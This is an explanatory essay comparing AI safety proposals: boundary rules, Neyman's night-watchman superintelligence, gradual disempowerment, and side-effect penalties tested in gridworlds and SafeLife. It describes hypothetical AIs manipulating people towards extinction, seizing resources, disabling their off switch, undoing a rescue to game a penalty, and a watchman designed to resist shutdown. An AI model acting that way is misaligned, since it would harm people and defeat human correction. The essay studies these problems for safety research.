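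Rules against crossing boundaries don't address D'Alessandro's other worry, that an AI might conclude people shouldn't have children. It might persuade them to stop, or buy up vital resources and refuse to sell them at prices families could afford. If every couple had one child, the population would fall from eight billion to about eight million in ten generations, without the AI ever touching anyone. D'Alessandro counts extinction by persuasion as a catastrophe even if everybody agreed to it, just as many people think a suicide under heavy pressure is terrible even though the person chose it.

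### An AI that wants to hurt somebody

Thomas Cederborg imagined Bob hurting Steve by secretly creating minds that Steve would care about and making them suffer. Designers could protect the created minds too, though a mind that suffers from its first moment had no prior boundary to cross. Cederborg's main concern is that Bob could keep finding other ways to hurt Steve after each fix.

Cederborg argues that if an AI much cleverer than its designers wants to hurt Steve, it will find methods that no human could have foreseen. This is true even if the AI sincerely cares about Steve's membrane, because it can refuse to pierce the membrane and still want to hurt him. Protection therefore has to begin when the AI acquires its preferences. Cederborg holds that any adequate formalism must give Steve meaningful influence over which preferences about him an AI adopts. He presents this condition as necessary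 but not sufficient.

Cederborg considers an AI that some researchers have proposed building, which would carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would collectively want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Many religious traditions have held that heretics deserve eternal torment, and Cederborg argues that a tiny group of fanatics could dominate the result. A superintelligence built exactly as intended would then try to punish Steve.

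His condition is narrower than protecting everything Steve cares about. Two people may care about the same monument but want opposite things done with it, so an AI couldn't protect everything they both care about. Each of them can still have a say over what the AI does to them personally.

The argument is strong when the AI is hostile, and it applies to any finite list of prohibitions. Cederborg acknowledges that it doesn't show membranes are insufficient when no clever AI wants to hurt Steve. Suppose 1,000 plans would serve an AI's purpose equally well, and ten of them would harm Steve through some gap in the rules. A hostile AI would always pick one of the ten, while an indifferent AI picking at random would do so 1% of the time.

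Real planners don't pick at random, though. Controlling farmland or energy helps with many purposes, so an indifferent AI could choose a harmful plan because it is efficient. Cederborg's condition wouldn't rule this out, since an AI that buys the harvest for fuel has no preference about Steve. The condition also loses part of the appeal of boundaries, because engineers would have to read an AI's preferences and decide which ones are about Steve. It isn't obvious whether a wish to demolish the street he lives on would count.

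### Losing influence one step at a time

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even if no AI wants to hurt anyone, people could permanently lose control of their civilisation through many small changes that each make sense to whoever makes them. Jan Kulveit told Critch in 2022 that others had already noticed boundaries, and co-author Nora Ammann now runs ARIA's programme.

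"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from why economies, states and cultures serve people at all. Voting and shopping help, but the paper suggests it may matter more that these systems can't work without people. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks can't treat them too badly. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. If AI did most of the work, every government could need its citizens less.

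A firm that keeps human managers loses business to one that doesn't. People consult AI advisers because the advice is good. The state taxes AI profits and pays an income to those who have lost their jobs, which helps them but leaves them dependent on a state that no longer needs them. The owners of AI companies use their wealth to push laws and public opinion towards more automation. In the milder outcome, people are rich but decide very little. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

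Everyone involved consented at every step, so a count of boundary violations could stay at zero. Nozick held that whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just, so a strict follower of his would accept the outcome. The better reply is that each person consented only to their own bargain. Someone who hires an AI bookkeeper agrees to cheaper bookkeeping, but nobody asked her to agree to the combined result of everyone's bargains. To object to that result, though, a boundary theorist has to say how much influence people should keep, and measuring bodily boundaries or information flow can't determine how much.

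Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and go extinct as a result, most likely in the 2030s.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios like this treat technology as if it developed by itself. They include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised resistance. Expectations also matter, as when a bank fails because its customers believe it will, so people who expect to lose their influence may act while they still have it. Jedlička is probably right that the future will contain more conflict and more reversals. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and they worry that people will have fewer means of resisting each year. A rule against crossing boundaries would help by keeping protesters safe, but it couldn't make anyone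 listen to them.

Their suggested remedies include measuring AI's share of national income, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more wealth a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and a country that adopts a limit on its own falls behind the others. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

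### A night watchman

If a few positive goals and a few limits are unavoidable, somebody has to enforce them. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, published in July 2025 by Eric Neyman, who works on aligning AI, describes a possible enforcer. Neyman borrows Nozick's name for a state that only protects its citizens from violence and theft, and his watchman would be an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that does something similar for the world. He learned only after writing it that Dalrymple and the engineer Eric Drexler had discussed nearly the same idea under nearly the same name in 2022.

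Neyman's version differs from Dalrymple's in what it guards. It would prevent invasions, genocide and biological attacks but leave ordinary murders to national police, and it would not be required to supply water. It would warn an invader that the attack can't succeed and, if necessary, destroy the invader's weapons without injuring anyone. Neyman assumes that developers have already learned to build AI that reliably does what they intend.

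Neyman gives even this minimal protector more duties. It must watch the world closely enough to notice a dangerous laboratory. It must stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence outside its control, and keep improving itself so that others can safely build stronger systems too. It must resist attempts to shut it down, except by a procedure agreed in advance. He also wants it to block extortion in negotiations, AI-enforced dictatorship and early claims to outer space. He argues that a 1700 treaty giving England the galaxy in exchange for Canada wouldn't deserve respect today, because the signatories couldn't speak for later generations or know what they were giving up.

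Neyman intends the watchman to be temporary. The major powers could change its duties or retire it by consensus. He wouldn't name any country in the rules, since today's powers may not matter in a century. The terms would need compromises from the start, perhaps including an exception for Taiwan.

Readers pointed out several weak points in Neyman's plan. One asked whether trespassing counts as violence, and what the watchman should do if a government started killing an ethnic group that then tried to secede. Another thought governments could not accept the plan with the extra duties, because most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense. A third feared that a single machine with a monopoly on force would disempower everybody. Neyman's alternatives include separate Chinese and American watchmen that oversee each other's side, and several systems that check one another.

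One insightful comment was about the disagreement point, which is what each country gets if talks fail. In international politics the last resort is war, so a watchman that forbids war changes the disagreement point. On Earth, the new fallback might be everyone's present property. Nobody owns property in space yet, so the powers would have to agree on who owns what there before the watchman could start.

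The same point applies within countries. Kulveit and colleagues describe the threat of revolt as one of the last checks on a bad government. A watchman that put down every armed uprising would remove that check, while one that allowed some would have to judge which were justified. A reader of Neyman's proposal noted that gradual disempowerment could still happen under the watchman, but suggested guaranteed peace might slow it by reducing the pressure on states to compete economically. Both effects seem real, and nobody knows which is larger.

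Suppose a watchman blocks rival superintelligences, including one that would have found a cure for cancer. It is then no longer simply failing to help the people who die of cancer, because it has stopped someone else from helping them.

### How long the list becomes

Each of these harms suggests an addition, and each addition requires a decision that boundaries don't settle.

| Harm | Possible addition | What somebody has to decide |
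|---|---|---|
| Food or water runs out | A guaranteed minimum for everyone | Whose resources to use |
| The air becomes poisonous | A limit on total emissions | Who may emit how much |
| An AI keeps a cure to itself | A duty to share treatments | Who pays |
| An AI that runs the economy stops | Enough notice for people to take over | How much self-sufficiency to pay for |
| An AI wants to hurt someone | A say for each person over its preferences about them | Which preferences are about a person |
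| People gradually lose influence | A minimum human role in work and government | How much wealth to give up for it |
| One country invades another | A protector stronger than any army | Who may change or retire it |

The guaranteed minimum fits Dalrymple's architecture well, because it can have a best possible score, as the prohibitions do. If a person needs 15 litres of water a day and gets x, the shortfall is

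max(0, 15 − x).

Someone who gets 12 litres has a shortfall of 3, and anyone who gets 15 or more has a shortfall of 0, so the AI gains nothing by providing more than 15. Limits on emissions work the same way.

But once a specification contains duties as well as prohibitions, the two can conflict. Suppose a town is starving and the only grain belongs to a merchant who won't sell. If the AI adds shortfalls and violations into one score, it will break into the granary whenever the town is large enough, so it is minimising a total again. If the prohibition always comes first, the town starves. D'Alessandro adds that absolute prohibitions give no guidance when every option breaks one, yet an AI forced to choose between a thousand deaths and human extinction must not treat them as equal.

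Nearly everybody wants drinkable water and breathable air, so the first two additions should lose the proposal little support. Disagreement grows further down the table, where the additions require people to give up wealth or power. Complete agreement is impossible anyway. Cederborg points out that if even two people each believe that a decent AI must torment the other as a heretic, no AI will satisfy both. Critch hopes for a fallback that everyone would have accepted in advance, but the same disagreement rules that out too.

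A list with only the first two additions is still short, and probably about as widely acceptable as any specification could be. It would suit Dalrymple's original purpose of getting people through a dangerous period alive. The fourth and sixth rows of the table matter more the longer that period lasts, because people who are safe and well fed can still forget how to run their own economy.

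## Do boundaries do better than penalties on side effects?

Another line of AI safety research tries to avoid listing harms at all. Its usual example is a robot that has to carry a box across a room with a vase in the way. The designer rewards the robot for delivering the box but forgets to mention the vase, so the robot knocks it over to save a second. Since nobody can list everything a robot shouldn't break, researchers at DeepMind and Oregon State University proposed a general penalty for changing the world more than the task requires. In the form used by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the AI maximises

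reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state).

Here d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. Breaking eggs can be worth it to make an omelette, but breaking a vase to save a second isn't. Designers have to choose both d and the baseline.

### Three ways to measure change

Relative reachability, the measure in the 2018 paper, counts the situations that the AI can no longer bring about:

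d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

R(x, s) is γ raised to the number of steps it takes to get from x to s, where γ is at most 1. A nearby state scores close to 1 and an unreachable one scores 0.

If a room contains ten vases and travel time doesn't matter (γ = 1), breaking one vase puts half of all possible arrangements out of reach, so d is 0.5. Breaking all ten leaves one arrangement in 1,024, so d is about 0.999. A cruder measure, which checks only whether the robot can get back to the baseline, gives 1 in both cases, so a robot that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the rest. Under relative reachability, each further vase adds to the penalty, though the first still adds about as much as the other nine together.

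Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation, which replaces states with goals:

penalty = λ × Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(doing nothing)

Qᵢ is the most that the AI could still achieve on goal i after acting or doing nothing, and λ plays the role of β. The goals can be random, because very different goals often need the same things. A robot that has smashed a factory's equipment is worse at nearly every factory task. In one test, five random goals were enough. The formula counts gains as well as losses because an AI that disables its own off switch becomes better at almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that gain.

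The future-tasks method turns the penalty into a bonus. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reason that side effects matter because people may want something else done afterwards in the same place. When the AI finishes its task, it receives

bonus = β × Σ F(i) × γⁿ,

where F(i) is the probability that task i comes next and n is the number of steps it would take. A robot that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it later, so it loses that part of the bonus.

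### Change compared with what?

The simplest baseline is the starting state of the world. In one of DeepMind's test worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so an AI with this baseline may take the sushi off the belt. The future-tasks bonus has the same effect unless it also has a baseline, because eaten sushi can't be used for later tasks.

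A better baseline is the world as it would have been if the AI had done nothing. With this baseline, the penalty doesn't push the AI to interfere with the customer, but it can lead the AI to undo its own good work. Suppose the AI earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the belt. Without the AI the vase would have broken, so an unbroken vase keeps adding to the penalty. After collecting the reward, the AI puts the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties.

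To prevent this, Turner and colleagues compare each action only with doing nothing at that moment. An AI that drops a vase from a tower could then escape the penalty, because a moment later the vase will break even if the AI does nothing. Simulating each action's later effects catches this case but not others. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, the AI opens a door on its way to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the AI closes the door again. The AI is penalized for opening the door whatever it does next, so the penalty gives it no reason to go back and close it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the AI's behavior with doing nothing for the whole task. In a predictable world, this gives the AI the same incentives as the kind of relative reachability that led it to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

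Closing the door and putting the vase back both return the world to its default. People want only the first because they want the vase intact in both cases. No baseline can distinguish the two actions without some information about what people want.

Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline for measuring side effects. If a car's AI does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes, so spilling the passenger's coffee incurs no penalty by comparison. If the penalty is heavy enough, the AI may do nothing useful. In Turner and colleagues' test worlds, finishing the task earned a reward of 1 but ended the AI's ability to pursue any other goal, which incurred a penalty of λ. When λ was above 1, the AI never finished the task.

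### What the experiments showed

The early tests used gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms made of squares. Turner and colleagues compared methods on five of them:

| Method | Keeps a crate out of a corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves its off switch alone | Doesn't undo a rescue | Lets a delivery through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability (baseline: inaction throughout) | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
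| Attainable utility (baseline: starting state) | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Attainable utility (baseline: inaction throughout) | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Attainable utility (baseline: inaction at each step) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The version that succeeded had a perfect model of its world, and a version that learned without one failed the off-switch test. In the 2020 gridworlds, the future-tasks method with a baseline avoided every side effect when its bonus could be calculated exactly. On the largest puzzle, the bonus had to be approximated with a neural network, and the AI averaged about one side effect per game, compared with three for an AI with no bonus.

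*SafeLife* is a harder test built on the Game of Life, in which the AI earns points for building or removing patterns and loses safety points for disturbing others. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) called side effects a large and unsolved problem. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation there with a single goal that the AI had derived from random exploration. It caused 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% as many side effects on the four tasks as the same learner without a penalty. It earned 11% more reward on the second task and less on the third. When the penalty was high enough, the AI stopped moving. The method therefore works beyond toy environments, but the scoring covered only one kind of damage, to one colour of cell.

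Later researchers have borrowed parts of the idea. In *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot that considers its next tasks avoids leaving a block where it will soon be in the way. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, applied a similar penalty to language models playing text adventures. Weaker models score each possible move, and the main model is penalized for every difference from the scores of a default move. The penalty rises after an ethical violation and falls after a move without one. With a target of 10%, the violation rate in one game was 10.9%, compared with 21.5% without a penalty, and the model earned only slightly less reward. The method still assumes a harmless default. These games had no option to do nothing, so Overman and Bayati used whichever move broke the fewest ethical rules, and the baseline therefore depended on someone's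 moral judgement.

### Too much of what?

Critch thinks that people who worry about "impact" are usually worried about boundaries. *«Boundaries», Part 3b* discusses impact alongside mild optimisation, the problem of building an AI that doesn't pursue its goal harder than it needs to. Critch suggests that "enough" usually means enough to keep some living or life-supporting system working, and that "too much" often means violating another such system's boundary. For example, a heating system has done enough when the people in the house are warm, and too much if it takes the power that keeps a neighbour's ventilator running. Encultured AI, a start-up whose 2022 plan Critch helped to shape, similarly expected that developers could often replace "minimizing side effects" with the more specific aim of respecting boundaries.

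Critch also wants an AI to have both a scope and a goal, like an electrician who is allowed to affect a household only through the repairs. He thinks it is a mistake to combine the two in one objective function, and a side-effect penalty does combine them.

### Harm, and the default it needs

Another proposal is to penalise only changes that leave somebody worse off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the harm of an action as

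harm = average of max(0, U(default action) − U(action taken)),

where U is how well off a person is, and the average covers what might have happened to that same person under the default.

Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are the same, but half of the people treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it. Treatment 2's harm is therefore 0.1, and treatment 1's is zero. An AI that subtracts a multiple of the harm from the expected benefit prefers treatment 1, as most doctors would. In a model of aripiprazole, a lower dose removed 90% of the harm and only 2% of the benefit.

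Whether an action counts as harm by this formula depends on the default action. A passer-by who doesn't treat a dying patient does no harm, because nobody expects passers-by to give treatment, but a doctor who neglects the standard treatment does harm, because her default is to give it. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), which uses a default level of welfare instead of a default action, acknowledges that reasonable people can disagree about the right level, as in cases of euthanasia.

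Choosing a default doesn't always settle what counts as harm. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2, or shoots Bob painlessly just before Eve can torture him to death. In both cases the causal structure is the same, and Bob ends up better off than if Alice had done nothing. Richens and colleagues want to count the theft as harm but not the shooting, so somebody has to decide each time whether Alice's effect on Eve counts. Under a boundary rule, both acts are wrong because Bob agreed to neither, though some people would excuse the shooting.

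In a comment on Part 3b, Lakin suggested that boundaries could supply the missing default, under which each person controls their own actions and mind and nobody may count on forcing anyone else to do anything. Agreements add a limited number of duties. The doctor, unlike the passer-by, has agreed to treat patients. To account for laws that require people to rescue strangers, Lakin says that everyone agrees to them by living in the society.

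Where people have made explicit agreements, this solves the baseline problem. It handles the winding road, because the passenger agreed to a drive, which makes following the road the default. But most people never agreed to their country's rescue laws in any ordinary sense, so whoever decides which unspoken agreements exist also decides the default. If an AI has run a town's water pumps for ten years without promising to continue, individual sovereignty alone doesn't determine whether the default is to keep pumping. In cases like this, the proposal mostly replaces the question of what the default is with the question of which agreements exist.

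Boundary theory also needs baselines. Dalrymple's test for piercing a boundary compares an action with what would otherwise have happened, and it requires a model of how people normally live. Still, a designer knows more about the normal condition of a human body than about the normal course of the whole world.

### Four cases

The table compares the approaches on four actions. It assumes that the default is to leave things alone and that the boundary rule protects only people.

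| Action | Relative reachability, future tasks | Attainable utility preservation | Counterfactual harm | Boundary rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felling an unowned forest | large cost | large cost | a cost only if somebody ends up worse off | allows it |
| Injecting someone with harmless saline against their will | almost no cost | almost no cost | none, if U covers only health | forbids it |
| Selling a popular product that ruins a competitor | some cost | some cost | counts the competitor's loss | allows it |
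| Giving a cure to a willing patient | little or no cost | a cost, because it is a change | none, if the cure never makes anyone worse | allows it |

The boundary rule is the only one that forbids anything outright. The others set a price, and a large enough reward can outweigh it.

The forest is the worst case for boundaries. Cutting it down rules out every future that includes those trees for decades, without breaching anyone's skin or home. Critch's definition of a living system covers trees and birds, so a designer could protect them, but a rule that protected every plant would also stop farmers from harvesting wheat.

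Penalties do worst on the injection because they measure the AI's options rather than the person's, and the AI can still do almost everything it could do before. The gridworld robots avoided people because a collision removed the person from the simulation, not because the person hadn't consented to being hit.

People can disagree about whether the product should be penalised. The competitor's collapse is a large and perhaps permanent change, but it came from customers' choices, and most societies want firms to face that risk. The cure is a problem mainly for attainable utility preservation, which treats a recovery like any other change. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising gains can prevent desirable change. Relative reachability has a worse problem if the baseline is a world in which the AI never acted and the patient died. Once the AI had earned its reward for the cure,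 it could reduce its penalty by letting the patient die.

### Using both

Since the approaches fail on different cases, a designer could combine them:

maximise reward − β × lost options, without violating any person's boundary.

If a designer combined a boundary constraint with a side-effect penalty, the constraint would stop the injection, the penalty would discourage felling the forest, and the willing patient would get the cure. A penalty that counts only lost options would not penalise the patient's recovery, but it would let the AI disable its off switch, so the designer would need a separate rule against that. None of the gridworld or SafeLife experiments tested this combination.

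The designer would also have to choose which options count. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the distribution of future tasks, F, from human feedback. If F covered things people might want to do for themselves, the AI would lose some of its bonus when they forgot how to farm, which a boundary rule ignores. This brings preferences back in, but only in the penalty. A mistake in F could make the AI too careless about forests or too cautious about markets, but it wouldn't permit the injection.
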